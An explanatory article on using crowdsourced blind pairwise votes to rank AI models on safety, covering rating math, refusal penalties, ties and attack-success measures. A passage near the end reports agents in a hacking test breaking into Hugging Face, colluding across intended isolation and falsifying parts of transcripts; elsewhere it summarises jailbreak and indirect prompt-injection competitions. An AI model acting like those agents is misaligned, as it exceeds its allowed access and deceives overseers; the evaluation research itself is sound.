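# Crowdsourced blind votes as a measure of AI model safety, and their reliability when votes are few

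## How does a blind vote on AI safety work?

In a blind vote on AI safety, members of the public compare answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote which. A website sends the same harmful or manipulative request to two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor picks the model that handled the request better, and the site combines all visitors' choices to rank the models. One request and its two answers make up a battle, and the visitor's choice is a blind pairwise vote.

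The models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a scam. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story or giving the model a role to play. Models also fail by refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to tell a worried parent which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

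Researchers usually look for these failures with fixed tests. They send a model a set of harmful requests and report its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which it complies. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a test set on national security and public safety, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one. Each model gets one score for producing harmful content and another for refusing the harmless prompts, so a reader can spot a model that looks safe only because it refuses nearly everything.

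A vote records a preference between two answers, so it produces neither figure. What that preference is about depends heavily on the ballot question, the exact wording that voters answer.

### Chatbot Arena, the original

The blind vote format comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and chooses the one that best fits their needs, and the site then reveals the models' names.

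Hiding the models' names is meant to keep brand loyalty from affecting the result. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but according to its *FAQ*, Arena excludes those votes from the public ranking, along with any vote cast after the names appear. The site draws new models after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Each vote involves two models, so each model had appeared in about 43,000 votes on average. In *$100M in eight months*, from around June 2026, the company's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, counted more than 82 million votes across the whole platform, which also ranks models for images, video and coding. LMArena, as the company called itself for a time, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models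 and which ones they release.

Other groups soon adopted the idea. *Music Arena* (2025), which applies it to computer-generated music, traces live voting on AI systems to Chatbot Arena and describes its later spread to speech, images, video and coding. Some of the later platforms are specialised and much smaller. On *SciArena*, researchers judging answers that draw on scientific literature have cast a little over 19,000 votes on 44 models.

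### One battle on TSArena

Arena asks visitors which model they prefer, and someone who wants forbidden help may well prefer the model that supplies it. TSArena (The Safety Arena) keeps Arena's procedure but changes the prompts and the ballot question. Its prompts are adversarial, meaning they are designed to draw a model into unsafe behaviour, and its voters decide which model handled the situation better. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, while TSArena's appear to come from the site's makers, who have asked for advice on their design.

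In a hypothetical battle, two models receive the same prompt from someone who claims to work at a bank and wants a text message that will get customers to "confirm" their card details. One model declines in a single sentence. The other also declines, but explains that banks do not collect card details this way and offers to write a message warning customers about the scam. The visitor sees the two answers without names, votes for the second, and only then learns which companies' models wrote them. The vote counts in the ranking as a win for the second model and a loss for the first.

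TSArena includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and others. Its battles fall into 12 categories:

- jailbreak resistance, harm refusal and manipulation detection;
- medical misinformation, financial fraud and child safety;
- privacy, hate speech and self-harm;
- truthfulness, professional refusal and balanced judgment.

The makers report a total of 500 battles. They do not report the number of votes, which cannot be inferred from the number of battles because a single battle can collect many votes or none. If the battles were divided evenly, each category would have about 42. For comparison, when a developer submits an unreleased model to Arena for testing, LMArena's leaderboard policy is to keep that model in circulation until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

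The makers' main reason for using a vote is independence from AI companies. The companies that build the most advanced models are largely the same ones that evaluate their safety, and even a well-meaning company has an incentive to grade itself leniently. The makers argue that public tests fill only part of this gap, because most of them measure what a model can do, such as how much it knows, and not how it behaves when a user tries to misuse it. A ranking that anyone can consult would let policymakers and researchers compare models without relying on the companies' own reports.

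They also argue that comparison picks up differences that a pass/fail test misses. In the bank example, both models refused, so a test that only checks for refusal would give them the same mark, yet one answer is plainly more useful to an honest employee who phrased a request badly. The example supports their argument, but it does not establish that the difference is one of safety, since a voter could prefer the longer answer for reasons that have little to do with risk.

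The makers acknowledge that voters may prefer a confident-sounding refusal to a more thoughtful one, and that the number of comparisons between any two models is still growing. They have no panel of expert reviewers and no weighted scoring, so a casual visitor's opinion on a medical answer presumably counts as much as a doctor's.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest way to summarise votes is the win rate, the share of a model's votes that it wins, regardless of opponent. It is easy to read but can mislead, because a model that happens to be paired with weak opponents will win more often than one paired with strong ones.

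Arena and most of the sites modelled on it therefore use a Bradley-Terry rating, which takes the opponents into account. Each model receives a strength score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one model beats the other. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

When the strengths are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. As a rises above b, the exponential term shrinks and the probability approaches 1. Equivalently, A's odds of beating B are exp(a − b) to one.

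A computer finds the models' strengths by searching for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 55 votes out of 100, the best-fitting difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20. With many models, the program has to find the scores that best fit all the pairs together. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, which explains the method for a site that compares synthetic voices, says that the fit uses the entire history of votes and that their order does not matter.

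The method can also predict results between models that have never been compared directly. Suppose A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at odds of three to one. Differences in strength add, so the odds multiply, and the formula puts A ahead of C at six to one, a winning probability of about 86%. This is very useful to a site with few votes, but it relies on the strong assumption that a single scale of strength describes everybody's choices. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) object in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a single score can systematically misrepresent users who want fundamentally different behaviour from a model. Safety voters could easily divide this way, since some may want a firm refusal and others an explanation and an alternative.

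A strength difference of 0.20 means little to most readers, so sites usually print ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. They multiply each strength by about 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and add a constant. A lead of 400 points then means ten-to-one odds of winning, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

To see how small a practical advantage can be, start from a 55% chance of winning. The odds are 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22 to one. The base-10 logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.087, and 400 times that is about 35. So a model that wins 55 votes in every 100 against a rival leads it by about 35 Elo points. Other leads convert in the same way:

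| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 35 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, the runner-up had 1,520 and the tenth model had 1,501. By the formula, the leader would beat the runner-up in about 51% of votes and the tenth model in about 54%. A rating is meaningful only in relation to the others on the same list, because the constant is arbitrary. TTS Arena centres its ratings around 1500, but it could add 200 points to every model without changing any prediction.

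The scale also shows why win rates can mislead when models face different opponents. Suppose a site's strongest model leads its weakest by 400 points. If model X has faced only the weakest and won 70% of its votes, its rating is about 147 points above the weakest model's. If model Y has faced only the strongest and won 50%, its rating equals the strongest model's, which is roughly 250 points above X's despite Y's lower win rate.

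Ties need a separate rule because the basic formula allows only a win or a loss. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an arena for voice models, lets people answer "both good" or "both bad" and records either answer as half a win for each model. That may be harmless for voice quality, but on a safety site the same rule would score two models that both helped a fraudster the same as two that both refused.

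A site can calculate a global rating for each model from all its votes, or a category rating from only the votes in one category. The software and IT category of Arena (2026) had 3,086,586 votes on the same November day. Gemini 4 Carbon led there too, but by one point, compared with seven overall. A safety site could rate each model separately on jailbreak resistance or medical misinformation if it had enough votes. Otherwise, it may rely on the global rating.

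### Libra's Safety Arena

TSArena asks one question about each pair of answers, while a project from December 2024, *Libra-Leaderboard*, asked for two judgments. In it, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) presented a ranking that combines safety with capability, and a voting site called the Safety Arena. They wanted the site to collect data and give the general public hands-on experience of AI safety.

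A visitor to the Safety Arena writes a prompt and can apply any of 12 ready-made modifications that imitate common kinds of attack. Two anonymous models answer. The visitor rates the answers for helpfulness and for safety, then chooses which model to continue the conversation with. Tutorials explain the risks and give examples, and an AI tool offers an analysis of the answers. This help probably makes voters better informed, but if visitors rely on the AI's analysis, their ratings partly reflect its judgment.

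Separate ratings for safety and helpfulness can reveal over-refusal, because a model that refuses a harmless question might score well on safety and badly on helpfulness. TSArena asks a single question, so each voter has to decide how much an unhelpful answer should count against a safe one, and nobody else can see how they weighed the two.

Li and colleagues planned to turn the visitors' feedback into safety and helpfulness scores that would count towards the main ranking. That ranking does not simply average a model's safety score x and its performance score y, both between 0 and 1. It measures how far the model falls short of a perfect score on both:

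combined score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

A model that scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for performance has an average of 0.70 but a combined score of 0.64. A model that scores 0.7 for each has an average and a combined score of 0.70. Because the formula favors balanced scores, strong performance cannot fully make up for weak safety, or the reverse.

The first release of Libra-Leaderboard ranked 26 models from 14 organisations, using a safety benchmark that drew on 57 datasets. Li and colleagues left out the arena's votes because the site had only just opened and had not gathered enough. That release is therefore evidence about safety tests but not about how well safety votes work. It is unclear whether a later release included the votes.

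### Safety rankings in 2026

Few others seem to have followed TSArena and Libra in using blind votes to assess safety. The safety rankings from late 2026 mostly rely on tests. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker the same month. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one for hidden instructions that attackers plant in material a model reads.

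Arena has also moved into safety. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 and argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. This argument supports watching models in ordinary use, but it gives TSArena only limited support, since a model could recognise a ready-made adversarial prompt as a test just as easily as a fixed benchmark. Arena's new alignment ranking assesses whether a model takes actions the user did not ask for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or claims to have finished a task when it has not.

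On 3 December Arena followed this with a ranking of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, go along with dangerous requests. According to 凤凰网, Arena picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in a sealed environment with no network connection. Other AI models, rather than Arena's voters, graded the results. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs, from 3.6% for the most cautious to 44.2% for the least. Arena describes the ranking as a preview, and it leaves out closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

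These figures are effectively attack success rates, and votes could not have produced them. They also weaken one argument for TSArena, because readers who distrust the laboratories' own reports can now consult several outside tests. The makers' other argument, that people comparing two answers can notice things a pass/fail test misses, does not depend on a shortage of tests.

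## What can a vote between two answers reveal about safety?

A vote records which of two answers a person thought was better, so it measures one model only relative to another. But safety is partly absolute, because an answer that gives a fraudster a working script is dangerous no matter what the other model wrote.

How much a vote reveals about that danger depends on the battle. When one answer is safe and the other dangerous, a vote for the safe one is good evidence. When both are dangerous, one of them still wins, perhaps because it is slightly vaguer or opens with a warning, and the winner's record improves just as it would after a flawless refusal. When both are safe, voters must choose on other grounds, such as clarity or warmth. TSArena asks voters which model handled the situation better, a question they can answer in all three cases, and its ranking pools all the votes.

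A vote also doesn't record how severe a failure was. If one model loses a battle because it repeated a mildly offensive joke, and another loses because it gave workable instructions for making a poison, each gets one more loss. A site could give some battles more weight, but its makers would then have to decide how much worse one failure is than another.

Bradley-Terry ratings cannot recover information missing from the votes. They measure models only relative to each other, so a site whose models all refuse to help fraudsters could show the same ratings as a site whose models all help them.

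### How the less safe model can win

Suppose model A gives dangerous help on 10% of prompts and model B never does. When both answers are safe, voters prefer A's 70% of the time, perhaps because A writes more warmly. When A's answer is dangerous, voters nearly always notice, and A wins only 5% of the time. A's share of all the votes is

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.63 + 0.005 = 63.5%

That win rate puts A about 96 Elo points ahead of B. A reader of the ranking would think A is the safer model, although only A ever gives dangerous help.

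Careless voters are not the cause. If they caught every single failure, A would still win 63% of the votes. The trouble is that nine battles in ten contain no failure, and in those battles the vote turns on something else. In general, if A fails on a share f of prompts, wins a share s of the battles in which both answers are safe, and wins a share u of those in which it fails, then

A's win rate = (1 − f) × s + f × u

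With s at 70% and u at 5%, A's position changes with its failure rate as follows:

| Share of prompts on which A gives dangerous help | A's win rate | A's lead over B in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.4% | 142 |
| 10% | 63.5% | 96 |
| 30% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −89 |

A keeps its lead until it fails on about 31% of prompts. If voters preferred the style of A's safe answers only 55% of the time, A could fail on about one in ten prompts and still tie with the other model.

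The table also shows that votes track safety when the prompts are hard enough. B comes out clearly ahead on prompts that draw a dangerous answer from A half the time. TSArena's use of adversarial prompts therefore helps, provided that the prompts still work on current models. Making them harder has a drawback, though, because more battles will then be between two dangerous answers.

The percentages here are hypothetical, and real voters may weigh safety and style differently. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study with clinicians, warns of the same problem in medicine, where a vote combines several qualities into one forced choice.

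### Ties and "both are bad"

A tie button would solve this only if voters pressed it whenever both answers were safe, even when they liked one more. The only decisive votes would then come from prompts on which A failed, and B would win 95% of them. Even if the site counted each tie as half a win, A would finish on 45.5%, behind B. But a question about who handled the situation better gives voters no reason to use the button this way.

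A draw is also harder to interpret than it seems. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined about 160,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, 30–40% of which voters had called a draw. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues replayed the battles in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far, and found that the predictions improved if draws didn't change the ratings. The relative gain was small, about 1.1% for Bradley-Terry ratings, but skipping the same number of updates at random produced no such gain.

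An AI model then labeled 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions labeled easiest and 35% more likely on those labeled most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw.

By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common when the models were closely matched, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. Both findings may be right. The correlation compares averages for whole pairs and measures how consistent the pattern is, so it can be strong even if the effect on any one battle is slight. Tang and colleagues looked at individual battles, where the questions vary enormously.

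On a safety site, the equivalent of a very easy question is a crude request that every current model refuses. Many ties on such prompts would suggest that the prompts are too weak to separate the models, which might still differ in safety under a better attack.

Users of Judge Arena, a site that compares AI models as graders, also found that a plain tie cannot separate two good answers from two bad ones. ChuckMcSneed, in *Add "both bad" option*, asked the site's makers for a button to mark both answers as bad. Another user complained that voters could not penalise two graders that both gave a high mark to poor work. A member of the company behind the site replied that A, B and tie already cover every outcome, and that adding "both bad" would lead to "both good" and "both mediocre" as well. This is a fair point about ranking, since none of those labels changes which model is ahead, but it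 is a poor argument on a safety site, where it matters if both models help a poisoner.

Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad. Voters did so in 17.0% of battles between May 2023 and August 2024 and called another 18.7% ties, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The rating methods mostly ignore the difference. Chen and colleagues count either verdict as half a win for each model. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena of AI agents, records "both unacceptable" separately but also rates it as a tie. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) drops ties and "both bad" votes from its main analysis, although they make up 27.5% to 38.0% of its records.

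Chen and colleagues suggest asking two questions about every battle: which answer is better, and whether each answer is acceptable. With the second question, voters on a safety site would mark about a tenth of model A's answers as unacceptable even while it was winning. They would need a clear rule for what counts as unacceptable. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments on AI answers, let raters reject both answers only for egregious faults and required them to pick a winner if both merely needed improvement.

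A written rule may not be enough, because people's standards change. Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. On fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so new, stricter visitors cannot explain all of the increase. These votes were about general quality, so they don't show whether judgments of danger drift in the same way. If they do, a safety site would report that unchanged models were becoming less safe. Keeping some old models in circulation would help correct for this. When Chen and colleagues used other models' votes to estimate the drift and subtracted it, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

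### Counting successful attacks

Crowds can also test safety without voting. On Gray Swan Arena, which is separate from the voting site despite the similar name, participants try to make models misbehave, and the organisers count how often they succeed. At its first event, in September and October 2024, 631 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models (Gray Swan, 2024).

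The company has since turned to testing AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which attackers planted instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

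The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the competition in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. *Test Safety at Scale*, a Gray Swan marketing page, lists more than 23,000 participants in total.

A success rate can be interpreted without comparing a model to others, and warmer or longer answers cannot raise it. It also shows differences that a vote would mostly hide. Under the formula for A's win rate, with the same preferences as before, the gap between failure rates of 0.5% and 8.5% changes the vote by about five percentage points.

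These rates still depend on who attacks and how hard they try. Participants could move freely between models, whose names Gray Swan hid, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, so a seventeenfold gap probably reflects a real difference. The absolute rates generalize less well. Dziemian and colleagues describe them as an upper bound on what a single-step attack would achieve, because participants knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker usually would.

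The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for a verdict, and they made 67,634 submissions. They succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

RedTeam Arena turns the attack into a game. Its first game challenges players to get a model to say a particular forbidden word. The result of a round is simply whether the player succeeds, and LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* explains how the site converts results into ratings. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, gives each player, model and prompt its own strength:

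P(player succeeds) = 1 / (1 + exp(model's strength + prompt's strength − player's strength))

This looks like the formula for votes, except that one side is a person. A model's score rises only a little when it resists a beginner and falls only a little when it loses to an expert. This accounts for the differences in skill that complicate Gray Swan's raw rates.

RedTeam Arena does not present its result as a safety ranking. It says that models that are easy to persuade "are not worse", only more controllable, and that whether this is good depends on the use. A novelist, for example, might want a model that can be persuaded to write swear words. The same success rate would look very different if the forbidden output were instructions for a weapon, so it measures safety only once somebody has decided that the behaviour is unsafe.

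An Elo rating on a safety site can come from an AI judge instead of human votes. *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rates 57 models on the safety of their Chinese-language answers, using 23,005 head-to-head comparisons. An AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, picks the winner of each. Human reviewers agreed with 98.5% of the 200 decisions the researchers checked. But DeepSeek-V3.2 is also one of the models being rated, and it finished eighth.

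LiveSecBench has the same limits as a vote, because its judge still compares one answer with another. The site rescales its ratings to run from 0 to 100, and the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 82.27. That score measures only how the model did against the other 56 models, so it doesn't mean the model behaved safely on 82% of prompts.

### What a clean record proves

Counting failures can also mislead when none are observed. An average TSArena category holds about 42 prompts. A model could answer that many without a failure and still have a true failure rate of about 7%.

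If a model fails on a share p of prompts, its chance of getting through n random prompts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% and treat anything higher as implausible. For small p, the rule of three approximates this value as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 42 prompts, the rule gives 3/42, or 7.1%, and the exact calculation gives 6.9%.

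A model that gives 42 answers without a failure could plausibly still fail 7% of the time. That rate would be alarming in a model with millions of users, so the 42 answers are weak evidence of safety. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The rule also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what the model will face, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. After 6,000 attempts to mislead an AI system with planted instructions had failed, the rule would have put the system's failure rate below 0.05%. Willison (2026) pointed out that the failed attempts offered no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

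One response is to measure how much a successful attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as reusable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none and put the cost above $14,000. It adds that this result is "not a certificate of safety", since the models withstood only the attacks that it ran.

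Every such count also needs a definition of failure, and reasonable people define it differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page gives results for 81 models on 400 harmful requests. The testers put each request to the models directly and used software to mark the replies safe or unsafe. The original version of the test combines its requests with 16 kinds of attack and uses different software to mark the replies. A model could therefore get quite different scores on two tests with the same name.

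In most scenarios in Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In those scenarios, an agent that did the damage and then told its user about it would have counted as withstanding the attack. A program checked the action, and an automated judge scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark that the researchers based on experience with earlier competitions.

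### What voters add

Voters can judge qualities that nobody has defined in advance. Most people could say which of the two refusals in the bank-scam example was better, though few could have written a rule beforehand for choosing it.

Comparing answers by vote becomes more useful as models improve. The AIMS Lab page lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top for the test to separate the best models. Votes can still distinguish between models that all refuse, because voters compare how well each refusal handles the person asking. Voters can also penalise refusals that are unnecessary or that lecture the user.

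Comparisons also have the advantage that people's preferences between answers are steadier than their standards for what is acceptable. Voters on Chatbot Arena became more willing to reject both answers during 2024, but Chen and colleagues found no trend over that period in how often voters favored the stronger model when they did pick a winner.

Votes are therefore better suited to comparing models that have already passed a separate test for dangerous help. A site that first excluded any model failing on 10% of prompts would have left model A out of the vote. Among the remaining models, it would be reasonable to measure voters' preference for warmer or clearer refusals, but the site should call this refusal quality rather than safety in general.

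Even a good judge of written answers sees little of what an AI agent does during a long task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A voter comparing two final replies could not have spotted any of this. Kovuru and Jannu's design would show voters a replay of each agent's actions. That might work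 for a task that takes minutes, but a volunteer could hardly watch more than a thousand very long runs.

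## What besides safety moves people's votes?

When both answers in a battle are safe, something other than safety must decide the vote. Data from general arenas, where people compare answers to everyday requests, give some idea of what that is. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, collected between April and July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, even though the two replies often barely differed.

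Mathematics allows a stricter check because answers are either right or wrong. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 math problems on which two AI judges agreed about whether each answer was correct. In 23% of these, only one answer was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67%, both answers were right, but voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Some of the AI judges' decisions may be wrong.

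The 74% affects the earlier example of model A, which assumed that A wins only 5% of the battles in which it gives dangerous help. If voters missed danger as often as they missed wrong sums, A could win up to 26% of those battles. It would then stay ahead of the harmless model until it failed on about 45% of prompts, instead of 31%. Danger may well be easier to spot than a slip in a discount calculation, but it may also be harder, for example when a medical answer is wrong in a way only a doctor would notice.

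### The refusal penalty

A refusal is usually the safe response to a harmful request, so a safety ranking depends heavily on how people vote when a model refuses. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied this in 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena battles. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the labeled answers held back from training.

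The labels separate ethical refusals, in which the model cites safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the ability or information. A disclaimer is an answer that attempts the task but includes a caveat.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
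| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. They were still associated with a win rate about 37 percentage points lower after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, the length of their answers and how closely each answer matched the prompt. Weak models that refuse often therefore don't explain the result.

Voters were only slightly more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was plainly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 796 of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of those battles, compared with 7% of the other 1,859. Excluding ties, they won about one in five battles on flagged prompts and one in nine on the rest.

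Even this improvement may not mean that voters approve of refusals. The figures pool all opponents, and on a harmful prompt the other model is more likely to have refused as well, which makes it easier to beat. Pasch also breaks the results down by type of harm, but two pairs of categories have identical rates despite very different numbers of prompts. That looks like a mistake in the table, so the breakdown is poor evidence about which harms voters take seriously.

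Longer ethical refusals also won more often, with a win rate 9 points higher for each standard deviation of added length. Pasch interprets this as voters rewarding refusals that include an explanation or an alternative, though length is only a rough measure of either.

Votes alone do not show what the refusal itself caused. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's analysis makes no causal adjustment. Kireyev gets closer to one by using the randomness in models' word choices, because of which the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In logs covering 15 models, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

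Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. For GPT-3.5 the estimate was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. The results suggest that refusals put some people off and that the size of the effect depends on who the users are, although leaving a chat is not the same as voting against a model.

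The penalty for refusing can also affect how models rank. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena votes to model how people choose between models that refuse more or less often. It finds that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

Honest refusals may also lose votes. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers the AI had made up than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. If voters on a safety site feel the same way, a model that invents a medical answer could beat one that admits it doesn't know.

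### Why a safety ballot could reward refusing too much

On Arena, voters wrote the prompt themselves and wanted an answer. Visitors to TSArena, a website about safety, seem to be judging which model better handled a suspicious request that someone else wrote, so a refusal doesn't deprive them of an answer they wanted.

Before looking at the votes, Pasch considered that people might see an ethical refusal as a legitimate safeguard and trust the model more for it. Arena's voters did not respond that way, but asking people to vote on safety is likely to encourage that response.

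To see what this could do to a ranking, suppose model C refuses anything that sounds risky, while model D refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. On 60% of the prompts the request is harmful, both models refuse, and each wins half the votes. The other 40% only sound risky, like the question from the parent about household cleaners. If voters dislike refusals as much as Arena's do and choose C's refusal only 5% of the time, C's win rate is

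0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%

which puts it about 131 Elo points behind D. If voters with safety on their minds choose the refusal 65% of the time, C's win rate is

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 56%

and C leads by about 42 points. The models and their answers are the same in both cases. Only the voters' attitude to refusal has changed, and the ranking now favors the model that would leave the parent without an answer.

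A site with no harmless prompts could not detect over-refusal, because C would never be wrong to refuse. TSArena's prompts are adversarial, so its voters may have few chances to penalise over-refusal. Mixing in harmless requests, as *Fortress* does, would give them more.

Visitors to Libra's Safety Arena can consult an AI tool's analysis of the answers, which might nudge them towards the model that refused. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI models acting as judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favorably than human users do, with no such gap for technical refusals.

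In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. Even when participants rated how ethically appropriate a response was, the way the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%.

A safety ballot might therefore reduce the penalty without reversing it. But the study's participants chatted with the model, which makes them more like Arena's visitors than TSArena's. The preference for partial compliance is also a problem, since partial help for a poisoner may still be dangerous.

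### Formatting, length and vocabulary

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to its content, such as whether it refuses. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, has published enough votes to measure this. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor picked a winner. For each battle, they reconstructed the text on the screen at the moment of the vote, then counted features such as bold phrases, headings and lists.

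They added these features to the Bradley-Terry formula. If a and b are the two models' strengths, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − g₁d₁ − g₂d₂ − …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, in standard deviations. Each g is a coefficient, fitted along with the strengths, that measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If the answers match on every feature, all the d terms are zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

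The coefficients are easiest to read as changes in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The second column below comes from a model that includes only formatting features. The third comes from a model that also includes length and several measures of language, and uses slightly fewer battles.

| Feature | Formatting only | Length and language added |
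|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | +16.8% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so it is nearly independent of the answer's length. The answer's readability added little.

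These effects are modest for a single vote. A model with 16.8% better odds would win about 54% of otherwise even matches, and the bold coefficient is worth about 18 Elo points. But scores at the top of a ranking are often close. On Arena's text leaderboard in November, 26 points separated the first model from the tenth.

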